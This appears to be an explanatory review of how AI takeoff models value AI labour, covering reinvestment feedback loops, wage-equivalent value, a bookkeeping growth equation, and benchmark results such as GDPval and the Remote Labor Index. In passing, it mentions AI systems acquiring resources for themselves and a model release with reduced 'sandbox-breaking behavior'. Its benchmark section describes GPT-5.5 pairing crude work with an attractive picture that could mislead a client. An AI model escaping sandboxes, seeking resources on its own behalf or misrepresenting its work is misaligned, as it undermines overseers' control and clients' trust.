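# The economic value of AI labour in models of AI takeoff and resource acquisition

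## What a takeoff model is and why it may need a wage

A takeoff model is a set of equations, usually run as a computer simulation, for estimating how fast AI could transform the economy. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having limited economic effect to doing most or all of the work that people do. Researchers define its start and end differently. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures the time from AI that can replace a leading company's whole coding staff to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The takeoff lengths from the two models are therefore not directly comparable.

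Most of these models start from compute, which means computing power and the chips and data centres that supply it. Researchers also keep finding algorithms that get the same result from less computation, so modellers use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company doubles its chips and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute goes up sixfold. The company can use that to train a more capable AI system or to run more copies of one it already has, where a copy is one running instance of the system.

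Other inputs describe the research process, such as how many people work on AI, how much AI speeds them up, and how quickly good ideas get harder to find. The model outputs dates and curves, such as when AI passes a given milestone, how long the next one takes and, in some models, how fast the whole economy grows. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses 8 parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. The AI Futures Project warns that data support only some of its model's parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

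### Three feedback loops

Takeoff models go beyond extrapolating past trends because the work AI does can help produce more or better AI, through software, hardware or money.

The software loop is the oldest of the three ideas. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. In the simplest modern version, described in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, AI takes over AI research, and better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) expresses the key step as a product, with the amount of AI labour equal to compute times efficiency. If a data centre runs 1,000 AI copies, each doing the work of one human researcher, and they find a way to double efficiency, the same data centre can then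 do the work of 2,000 researchers. The next doubling comes sooner only if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

Two recent papers estimated whether the feedback loop from AI to AI research is strong enough to sustain acceleration. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimated that each doubling of cumulative research effort yields about 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. The central estimate is just above the 1 that self-sustaining acceleration requires. In his model, AI must also take over new research tasks fast enough, since otherwise the tasks left to people hold up everything else. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) judged the loop too weak at present. By their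 rough calculation, a one-point gain on a standard index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The actual figure since coding agents arrived has been around 9%, though it is rising.

Neither calculation includes a price for AI work. Tadepalli counts effective compute in researcher-equivalents. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the software loop requires AI's capabilities to improve algorithms but doesn't require them to raise economic output, so progress could accelerate inside a company while the economy outside hardly moved. They do use prices to estimate the strength of the loop, taking the shares of a research budget spent on staff and on computing as a guide to how much each contributes. But these are the prices of research inputs, and neither calculation requires knowing what a copy's work would sell for.

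In the hardware loop, AI designs better chips or better ways of making them. The historical returns to this kind of work have been very high. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011 while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. That is nearly five doublings of computing power for every doubling of investment. Human engineers did that work, and the loop starts to matter when AI does a large share of it. A modeller could count AI chip designers in researcher-equivalents too, but a better design has no effect until someone pays to manufacture it. The AI Futures Model leaves out hardware research and chip production. AI Futures Project forecasters still left them out in their 2026 update, but shortened some of their takeoff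 forecasts by hand to compensate.

In the third loop, AI does work that customers pay for, the owner spends the proceeds on compute, and the new compute runs more copies that do more paid work. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the job of a human knowledge worker, which could bring in $20 an hour or even $200. At those rates, the owner would want as many chips as the factories could supply. If the chip's work brought in only $1 an hour, the owner would lose money on every chip and the loop would never start. The two cases differ only in what the work is worth, so a model of this loop has to include that value in some form.

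Cunningham and colleagues represent the economic value of AI labour as an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when AI capability rises by 1%. Output can mean the GDP of a country or the revenue of a single AI firm. If the elasticity is zero, there is no money loop, and their condition for acceleration reduces to the condition for software alone. They found little direct evidence of how large the elasticity is for the economy as a whole.

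A wage is one way to put a value on AI labour, but some models do without it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the whole economy, converts investment into effective compute, effective compute into automated tasks, and automated tasks into economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. It derives the value of AI labour from its model of production. A wage is more convenient for modelling a single AI system or company, because people already sell the same work and its price is on record.

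The loops also reinforce one another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy where AI does all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors, and higher output pays for more research. Within six years, growth in the simulation reached a singularity, a date at which the equations go to infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes such infinities literally. Some factor missing from the equations must start to limit growth before that date.

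### Wages, capital and growth

A wage is the price of labour. How much an employer will pay depends on marginal product, the extra output that one more worker adds. LibreTexts' *The Theory of Labor Markets*, a chapter from an open textbook, gives the example of a worker who makes two widgets an hour, which the firm sells for $4 each. That worker brings in $8 an hour, so a profit-maximising firm will pay up to $8 an hour. A small firm's fifth bookkeeper may add far less than its first, and the most the firm will pay is the value of what the fifth adds, not the average across all five.

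Capital is the buildings, vehicles, chips and other equipment that a business uses repeatedly to produce things. Depreciation is the loss of capital to wear or obsolescence. A chip that still works perfectly can lose most of its value because newer chips do the same job for less.

Economists take the money loop seriously because AI blurs the line between labour and capital. A company today can spend its profits on a bigger factory, but it cannot manufacture the people to staff it, so each extra machine tends to add less than the one before. A copy of an AI system does the work of a person, and a company can buy it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed the economic models of this case and found that machines able to replace workers in production would raise growth dramatically, even if AI did no research.

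A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, so the yearly increase gets larger as the total does. Its doubling time, the number of years it takes to double, is roughly 70 divided by that percentage, so something growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years and something growing 20% a year in about three and a half. Under exponential growth, the doubling time stays the same. If it keeps getting shorter, growth is faster than exponential. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, for example, robots double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

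### A bookkeeping system for hire

In this example, a company owns an AI bookkeeping system, much like the AI accountant that the writer J. Storrs Hall once described, and rents it to small firms. Eight symbols describe its business. The figures are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates of any real system.

| Symbol | Meaning | Bookkeeping example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of copies | 100 |
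| w | Wage-equivalent value: what it would cost to have people do the work that one copy does in a year | $60,000 |
| c | Running cost: the yearly cost of compute, power and human checking for one copy | $20,000 |
| v | Net value: w minus c | $40,000 |
| k | Hardware price: the cost of buying enough hardware to run one more copy | $50,000 |
| s | Reinvestment share: the fraction of net value spent on more hardware | 0.5 |
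| δ | Wear-out rate: the fraction of hardware lost to age or obsolescence each year | 0.2 |
| γ | Growth: the yearly rate at which net value per dollar of hardware rises | 0 at first, then 0.1 |

Because the company owns its machines, the compute in c covers only hosting and upkeep. The purchase price belongs in k, and including it in c as well would count it twice. v is the most that one copy could earn for its owner, so the company gets the full $40,000 only if its clients pay as much as they would pay people for the same work.

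Suppose they do. In the first year the 100 copies earn $4 million after running costs. The company puts half of that into hardware, which at $50,000 apiece is enough for 40 more copies. Meanwhile a fifth of the old hardware drops out, taking 20 copies with it, and the year ends with 120. In symbols:

growth rate of N = s × v/k − δ = 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.2

At 20% growth a year, the number of copies doubles in 3.8 years if the company buys hardware once a year, or in 3.5 years if it buys continuously. If v were $20,000, purchases would only replace the hardware that wears out, and at any lower v the business would shrink, however good the bookkeeping was.

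Economists have long used equations of this form. In Trammell and Korinek's version, capital grows at the saving rate times A, minus depreciation, where A is the number of machines one machine can build in a year. Here v/k takes the place of A. One copy's net earnings for a year would buy eight tenths of another copy.

So far v/k has stayed at 0.8, which gives ordinary exponential growth, but it could rise. The system may learn to handle tax returns, which raises w, or need less checking, which lowers c. Cheaper chips, or algorithms that fit more copies onto each chip, would lower k. The software and hardware loops therefore affect the company's finances through γ. Better algorithms also let machines the company already owns run more copies, so it makes sense to define γ per dollar of hardware and not per copy. If v rises by 10% a year while k stays constant, v/k goes from 0.80 to 0.88 to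 0.97, and the number of copies grows by 20%, then 24%, then 28%. After four years the company has about 255 copies, compared with 207 if γ were zero.

Everything here depends on w, the wage of a human bookkeeper. This wage is different from the fee that clients would pay for a machine and from the benefit they get from tidy accounts. It also cannot stay fixed if copies of the machine become plentiful, an effect that the economist Robin Hanson included in an early growth model of machine labour.

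A forecaster who can estimate only the level or the growth of net value well needs to know which matters more. The level is net value at the start, $40,000 in the example, and it sets the pace of the first doubling. Growth affects the later ones, and a high γ speeds up every later doubling. Which matters more may depend on the length of the forecast.

The last question is how far earnings turn into resources. Resource acquisition means that a company, or an AI system acting for itself, gains control of compute, money, energy, equipment or human labour. The equation assumes that whoever has the money can buy the hardware, and that the money comes from sales. The second assumption already fits AI companies poorly because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, outside investors betting on future revenue finance most of their spending.

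## What the wage-equivalent value of an AI system measures

The $60,000 a year in the bookkeeping example is a replacement cost, the amount that people would charge for the same work. Statisticians use replacement costs to value work that nobody pays for. For unpaid housework, the United Nations recommends multiplying the hours worked by the gross wage of employees who do equivalent work. AI labour raises the same problem because it has no wage.

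The wage used to value work should depend on the task, regardless of who or what does it. ISWGNA's *Guidance note on unpaid household activities*, from an international working group on national accounts, calls for specialists' wages but warns against using the pay of highly qualified people for jobs such as preparing meals. By the same logic, an AI system that could pass a medical exam should be valued at a bookkeeper's wage while it keeps books.

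People also have to check what the system produces and fix what it gets wrong, and the cost of their time comes off the total:

wage-equivalent value = (human hours replaced × wage for that work) − (human hours spent checking and repairing × wage of the people who do it)

If a job mixes several kinds of work, the first term has to be calculated separately for each kind and then added up. Two hours of data entry at $20 an hour and one hour of tax advice at $90 an hour come to $130. Multiplying all three hours by the average of the two wages would give $165, because that average gives tax advice half the weight when it takes only a third of the time.

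Several published measures use part of this formula. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, prices each task at the hours an expert needs times the median hourly wage in that occupation. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) prices only the hours saved. In its worked example, modifying a piece of software takes 3.54 hours without AI and 0.30 hours with it, so at $50.89 an hour the saving is about $165. Both times are estimates by Anthropic's Claude model, not measurements. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to net value. It multiplies hours by wage, gives no credit if an AI judge prefers the expert's version, and subtracts the cost of running the system.

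The wage-equivalent value of an AI system also depends on which people it replaces. When Zeinali and colleagues compared the same AI output with the work of experts who used AI, its net value per unit of energy fell by 70%. The assisted experts worked faster, and the AI matched their work only about half as often.

Wages cause a similar difficulty because AI can change them. Zhu (2026) argues in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents* that where AI is a perfect substitute for people, no employer will pay a person more than the compute for the same work costs. For work that needs a frontier model, Zhu's illustrative wage ceilings are between $1 and $10 an hour. If bookkeepers' pay fell that far, a calculation at the new wage would put the system's net value near zero, even though it was doing the same work as before. Using a wage from before AI entered the occupation avoids this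 and is better for measuring how much work a system does, but it is a poor guide to what the owner can charge once many copies compete.

### A job that pays $60 an hour

In a hypothetical example, an AI system takes over 70% of the hours in a job that pays $60 an hour, and people spend 15% of the original hours checking and correcting its output.

| Per hour of the original job | Amount |
|---|---|
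| Human time replaced (70% of $60) | $42 |
| Checking and repair (15% of $60) | −$9 |
| Wage-equivalent value | $33 |
| Compute | −$4 |
| Net value | $29 |
| Price, if sellers compete | $6 |
| Left for the seller after compute | $2 |
| Left for the buyer after paying the price | $27 |

The bookkeeping example counted human checking as part of the running cost, c. Here we subtract it from the value instead. Net value is $29 either way ($42 − $13 or $33 − $4), as long as the checking is subtracted only once.

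The hourly price can settle anywhere between $4, below which the seller loses money, and $33, above which the buyer would do better to hire people. A seller with no rivals could charge close to $33. If several companies offer equally good systems, they can undercut each other, and the price might end up near $6. The value of the work would then be five and a half times the seller's revenue, so a forecaster who used either figure as an estimate of the other would be wrong by that factor.

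Real spending shows a gap of this kind. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used company payment records to compare spending on freelance marketplaces with spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, each dollar cut from freelance spending came with 3 cents of additional AI spending. Among firms in the middle group for reliance on freelancers, the figure was 30 cents. The records don't show what firms spent on engineers and other systems to make the AI useful, so the cost of replacing a dollar of freelance work is probably higher.

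At a price of $6 an hour, the seller has $2 left after paying for compute, and that $2 must cover staff, research and training the next model. The seller can therefore reinvest at most $2 an hour, not the full $29.

The buyer saves $27 in this example, but the total benefit could be larger or smaller than the wages saved. A shop that gets its accounts the same evening may avoid a bad purchase the next morning. A chess club that would never have paid a bookkeeper may get only a few dollars' benefit from tidy accounts, whatever a bookkeeper would have charged. Economists sometimes value time by opportunity cost, meaning what the person could have earned doing something else. If a lawyer who bills $200 an hour does her own accounts, an hour saved is worth $200 by this measure but only $30 at a bookkeeper's rate. *Household Production, Leisure, and Living Standards* gives a theoretical justification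 for the replacement-cost method but concludes that the measure is generally incomplete. Fan and Nguyen warn that their total isn't an estimate of added GDP, since an hour freed doesn't necessarily lead to an hour's extra output.

The value of the work doesn't depend on what the system costs to run. If a better chip halves the compute bill to $2, net value rises to $31, but the work is still worth $33. A wasteful system that used $20 of compute on the same job would be worth no more to the customer.

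Finally, $33 is the value of work that somebody needs done, and an additional copy may have no such work to do. Multiplying the value of an average copy by the number of copies gives a reliable total only while there is work for all of them.

### Five hard cases

If an AI system does nine tenths of a job but cannot finish it, it saves 90% of the wage, or $54 of the $60 before subtracting time spent checking, only if a person can do the last six minutes of each hour's work in six minutes. If the person first has to spend 19 minutes working out what the system did, the job still takes 25 minutes of human time and the saving is $35. If the law requires the person who signs the accounts to have prepared them, the saving is zero. The measure should therefore be based on the hours people still work rather than the share of tasks the system can do.

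Scoring failed work at zero, as Zeinali and colleagues did, is probably too harsh. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-rate GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's. The experts most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic.

AI systems that can do only part of a job may also be around for a long time. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) modelled the cost of making AI more accurate and found that the final gains in accuracy are disproportionately expensive. For many tasks, the cheapest arrangement is to buy a fairly accurate system and pay people to do the rest.

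A system that works fifty times faster than a person can do a year's bookkeeping in about a week. If it has enough clients to fill the year, its yearly value can reach fifty salaries. The wage-equivalent measure still works here as long as it counts finished work rather than hours of running time. But the people who check the work are no faster than before. In the $60 job, people still spend 45% of the original hours on checking and their own share of the work, so even an instantaneous machine would make the job only 2.2 times faster.

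The gap was larger in Patwardhan and colleagues' data. An expert took 404 minutes on an average task and GPT-5 was 90 times faster. Reviewing its output took 109 minutes, however, and experts preferred that output to a human's only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes every other task from scratch, the average time with GPT-5 is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is 1.12 times faster than working alone. Letting the expert ask the model again, as often as necessary, raises this to 1.39. The older GPT-4o was 327 times faster than the expert at producing a draft, but using it once and then fixing the result took longer than not using it. Its wage-equivalent value under that arrangement was negative.

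Redoing everything from scratch is a pessimistic assumption. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) recalculated the GPT-5 figure on the opposite assumption, that failed drafts take no time to fix, and got 3.6. As long as every output is reviewed, better model accuracy can't raise the speedup above 3.6, and only faster review or less of it can.

People can review less of a tool's output if they know where errors are likely. *The Checking Problem* (2026) found that reviewers had to check all the output of a tool that gave no sign of its confidence. When the tool cited its sources and stated how confident it was, they could leave about half unread and still meet the error limit in most configurations.

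Lijo also calculated when it pays to stop checking altogether. In his model, an error takes a certain average time to find, and checking is worthwhile only if the share of drafts with an error is above

time to find an error ÷ (cost of an error that gets through − cost of repairing it).

If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600, the threshold error rate is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that a system was below that, the owner would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Stopping too early makes the system look better than it is. In an experiment on AI reviewers, Lijo told them that 3% of drafts had an error when the true figure was 30%. They checked far less, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when he gave them the true rate. Counting only the time spent would have made the careless reviews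 look like a gain.

The wage-equivalent measure fails for a system that does work no person can do, because there is no wage for that work. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell made a related point about new products. In an economy that produced only horses, having more horses would make someone better off, but perhaps never as well off as a middle-class American today. If no number of people could do what a system does, its replacement cost is infinite or undefined, and neither can be used in a growth equation. The alternative is to estimate what buyers would pay for the result. Work that people could do but never would, such as reading ten million invoices overnight, does have a replacement cost, but it is absurdly high, so what buyers would pay is again the better guide.

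Copies of an AI system may all make the same mistake, which can cost more than the same number of independent errors. Suppose each copy gets one tax return in a hundred wrong. If the errors are independent, about ten returns in a thousand will be wrong, much as they would be if a thousand bookkeepers had each prepared one. If every copy errs whenever one does, about one batch of a thousand returns in a hundred will be entirely wrong and the rest will be correct. The average number of errors is the same, but the cost may differ because a firm that can cope with ten angry clients could be bankrupted by a thousand. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost figures leave out catastrophic mistakes.

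Shared errors also undermine some of the checks. Asking a second copy or running the first one again is useless if both copies misread the same rule. A run of clean drafts on one kind of tax return is weak evidence about another kind. However, a shared mistake needs to be found only once, and a single correction then fixes every copy, which is not true of a thousand bookkeepers. The measure works here if the cost of errors is calculated for all the copies together, because multiplying the cost for one copy by a thousand can be badly wrong.

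Suppose translators of a rare legal language earn $200 an hour and the whole world needs 2,000 hours of their work a year. The wage-equivalent value of an hour of AI translation is $200, before subtracting the cost of checking it. But the total is only $400,000 a year, however many copies of the AI the owner runs. The measure therefore holds for each hour of work, but calculating the total value also requires a limit on the number of hours.

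Fan and Nguyen's data show why a forecast of total value has to account for the volume of use as well as the average wage. Between January 2025 and February 2026, Claude's users spread from software into teaching, sales and office work, and the average wage attached to a conversation fell by 5.5%. Yet the estimated total value of the time AI saved more than doubled between August 2025 and February 2026, mostly because people had many more conversations.

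### When a machine takes over a task

The standard rule in economics is that a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine does it at the same cost as a person or more cheaply. The comparison is between costs per unit of output. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, writes it as

yearly cost of the machine ÷ its output ≤ wage ÷ the worker's output.

In his example, an accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns, but also completes fewer accounts in a year. The cost per account therefore differs by much less than thirty to one, so the low wage protects the Malawian accountant from automation less than it appears to.

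In the bookkeeping example, one copy costs $20,000 a year to run, and its hardware loses $10,000 a year in value through wear (a fifth of $50,000). The total is $30,000 before interest, half the $60,000 that people cost. But being cheaper than people isn't enough to start the money loop. If people would do the work for $35,000, a copy would still be cheaper, but its net value would be $15,000 a year, less than the $20,000 needed to keep the number of copies from shrinking.

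When a machine's cost is compared with a human wage, it has to include the cost of verifying the machine's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses separate equations for the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result, and the two can differ greatly. A machine may draft a contract for a few cents, but this saves little if a lawyer needs all day to check that it's sound.

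Applying the rule to one task at a time can also give the wrong answer. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) studied jobs in which every step has to be completed. In one of their examples (taking the time units as minutes), a step takes a person 8 minutes. Checking an AI attempt takes 6 minutes and 70% of attempts succeed, so getting a successful one takes an average of 6 ÷ 0.7, or 8.6, minutes of checking, and the person should do the step. If two such steps are adjacent and the person checks only the final result, both succeed 49% of the time. The expected checking time is then 6 ÷ 0.49, or 12.2, minutes, compared with 16 minutes by hand, so the pair is worth automating even though neither step is on its own. If a step that AI does badly separates them, people do all the steps themselves.

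The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If the system fails the same way on every attempt, the retries never end. The calculation also leaves out the cost of compute, as if the firm paid a flat subscription.

AI can do more work than firms use it for. Li and colleagues estimated that, of the wages paid for tasks involving computer vision, only about 11% go to tasks that firms acting on their own would find worthwhile to automate. Adapting a system to a task has a fixed cost, and most firms have too little of the work to recover it. The share rises sharply if one provider can spread that cost over a whole economy. Latham-Proença lists other obstacles, including regulation, expensive finance, unreliable power, customers who prefer humans, and a shortage of engineers.

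Automating one task may not save a worker time if her other tasks depend on her having done it herself. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell described an example he got from Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI. She had to explain an idea to him by email and then discuss it with him on a video call. AI might have written the email better and faster, but she would then have had to study its wording before the call, which would have taken longer than writing the email herself. A forecast that counted the email as automated would have predicted a large gain in her productivity, and there was none. Once AI can handle the call as well, it could take over both tasks at once, so Trammell expects the effects of automation to arrive later and more suddenly than task-by-task forecasts imply.

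## How much AI labour is worth and costs today

To estimate a replacement cost, researchers have to decide whether an AI system's work would have replaced a person's. They usually collect jobs that people did for a known price, give the same jobs to the system, and credit it with the price of each job it does well enough.

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, from early 2025, consists of more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, worth over $1 million in total. The coding jobs ranged from small bug fixes to features worth $32,000, and automated tests checked whether the code worked. In the management jobs, the system chose among competing proposals and got credit if it picked the same one as the original manager. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the coding jobs and 44.9% of the management jobs,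 for notional earnings of about $403,000. The management score probably overstates what the system could do, because even a random choice among proposals is sometimes right.

GDPval, which OpenAI released later that year, covers many more kinds of work. Patwardhan and colleagues started from the nine largest sectors of the US economy and chose 44 mostly digital occupations with large total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts compared AI output with a human's without being told which was which, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. Together, the 44 occupations earn $3 trillion a year, but multiplying that by 47.6% wouldn't give the value of the work AI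 could do, because there are only 30 tasks per occupation and all of them are self-contained and done on a computer.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI on whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought old work samples from freelancers for an average of $41 each and ended up with 240 projects, including 3D product models, floor plans, animated adverts and music. Each comes with the brief, the input files, the finished work, and the hours and price the freelancer reported. On average, a project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, or about $22 an hour, though the median cost was $200. Three graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, and the majority decides.

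When the index came out in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5% of the total. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the money. Its share of the money may have been lower by chance, rather than because it could do only low-priced work. Half of the projects cost $200 or less and the most expensive cost over $10,000, so six projects picked at random would usually average well below the mean of $633. With so few completed projects, the dollar totals are mostly luck. GPT-5 earned $1,180 from four projects, while Grok 4 earned $858 from five.

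Fan and Nguyen's wage-weighted estimates of the time that Anthropic's Claude saves are based instead on work that people chose to give it. People learn what a system does badly and stop asking for it, so these data probably lean towards its successes. The totals are also sensitive to Claude's guesses at task times. In the software example, the saving drops from $165 to about $87 if a person would have needed 2 hours rather than 3.54.

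### The standings in late 2026

On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

| Date | Best system | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The latest score comes from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported the model's release that month. All the other models in Anthropic's comparison scored far lower. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 21.3% of the projects, GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, and Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, 17.9%. A forecaster who took any of those three as the state of the art would have estimated it at about half its actual level.

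Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better working conditions. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the first systems had a budget of $30 per project and a time limit of one hour. A human animator would also struggle to finish a one-minute advert in an hour without the usual software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 each system had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI agent also criticised each draft and sent it back for revision.

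It is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the gain. Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and more software than the launch systems but reached only 3.75%, so those two changes alone can't have contributed much.

Progress on GDPval has become harder to follow. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%. OpenAI then reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) noted. In November, OpenAI reported a result for GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor. Forecasters can learn something about the rate of improvement from this difference, but they can't infer either model's score.

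### Why the scores differ so much

In early 2026, the best AI systems scored 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares these two tests with APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and on which the top score was 30%.

Task length doesn't explain why AI does better on some benchmarks than on others. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, at about two hours each, yet GDPval's seven-hour tasks were much easier for AI. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate doesn't fall on projects that take humans longer. AI still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but it can produce in minutes some code or digital art that would take a person hours.

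The kind of output matters more. AI systems are good at producing documents and spreadsheets, which are the output of most GDPval tasks. Most projects in the index require visual or audio output, for which the system has to operate design software and detect when the result looks wrong.

Scores also depend on the choice of tasks. APEX-Agents uses tasks that language models helped make harder. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) cover only fields where they expect frontier AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model they tested scored 12%, in the same month that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the index. None of these tests is a random sample of paid work, so their scores don't measure the share of the economy's work that AI can do.

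The graders also use different standards. GDPval's experts say which of two pieces of work they prefer, while the index's graders say whether a client would accept the AI's version. A third method is to give partial credit, which can produce a much higher score than grading by acceptance. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems real tasks from their own research organisation and graded them by the standards for employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but the organisation would have rejected or revised every output. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met the employee standard.

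The systems did better at coding and data analysis than at work that is hard to specify. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Nobody had told it to check for that, but a competent researcher would have checked anyway. GDPval mostly avoids this problem by putting all the context in the prompt. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, they performed worse.

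Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. In practice, a wage-equivalent value would arise more like this, with the employer handing over a task once the output no longer needs fixing.

Using AI graders can make estimates less accurate. The Center for AI Safety calibrated one to agree with human graders about older models, which had completed 3.3% of projects. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human graders found 6.25% and 8.33%. The ranking was still about right, but a forecaster relying on the AI grader's scores would overestimate growth as well as current performance, because those scores show a more than fivefold improvement over the older models when the true improvement was two- or threefold.

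Even the human graders judge the work under different conditions from a paying client. At launch, they spent an average of 11 minutes on each project and had the freelancer's finished version to compare with the AI's. A client has no finished version for comparison and can easily miss some defects. For example, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, untextured 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, along with an attractive picture it had made with an image generator. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work.

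These tests are also biased against AI in one way, because they allow only one attempt, while a client can ask for changes. Some failures are easy to fix. On GDPval, a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work removed black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files. This and other small changes raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

The Remote Labor Index is probably the best of these tests for estimating w, because it has a real price for every project and measures whether the work would be accepted. But it covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes projects that require talking to the client.

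### What the work costs

A client who lets an AI system try each project first, and hires a freelancer only if it fails, saves money if

cost of the attempt < chance of success × the freelancer's price.

Fable 5 succeeded 15.8% of the time, so the break-even cost of an attempt at an average $633 project was $100, while the budget was $150. For Opus 4.8, the break-even cost was $53 and the budget was $50. Most attempts cost less than the full budget, so both systems may have saved money, but only a little, and not counting the time spent checking the results. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the break-even cost rises to $261, so an attempt that costs at most $150 saves the client at least $111 on an average project. On a median project, which costs only $200, the break-even cost is $83, so the same attempt could still lose money.

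These figures assume that success is equally likely at every price, but they show that net value can rise from around zero to clearly positive in a few months while the value of the work stays the same.

Mazeika and colleagues have their own measure of savings, autoflation, which is how much the total bill falls when each project is done by whichever is cheapest, the freelancer or an AI system that succeeded at it. If every AI system fails, the project costs only what the freelancer charged. The measure therefore leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as if the client knew in advance which projects AI could do.

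The blogger caseymilkweed's *Compute as People* collects figures from two earlier studies on what an hour of AI work costs. In METR's tests on software tasks, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost at $143.61 an hour. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, an eight-hour run cost about $123 in model fees (about $15 an hour), compared with $1,855 for a human expert (about $232 an hour).

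The METR figure covers only successful runs. Once failed runs are counted, an agent that succeeds half the time costs twice as much per finished job. Failures can make long jobs disproportionately expensive. An agent with a 95% chance of getting through each hour's worth of work without a fatal mistake will finish 66% of eight-hour jobs but only 23% of 29-hour ones. Paying for the failures multiplies the cost of a finished job by 1.5 for the eight-hour jobs and by 4.4 for the 29-hour ones. The Center for AI Safety accepts that longer coding jobs are harder, but its own results show that this calculation doesn't apply to freelance work in general.

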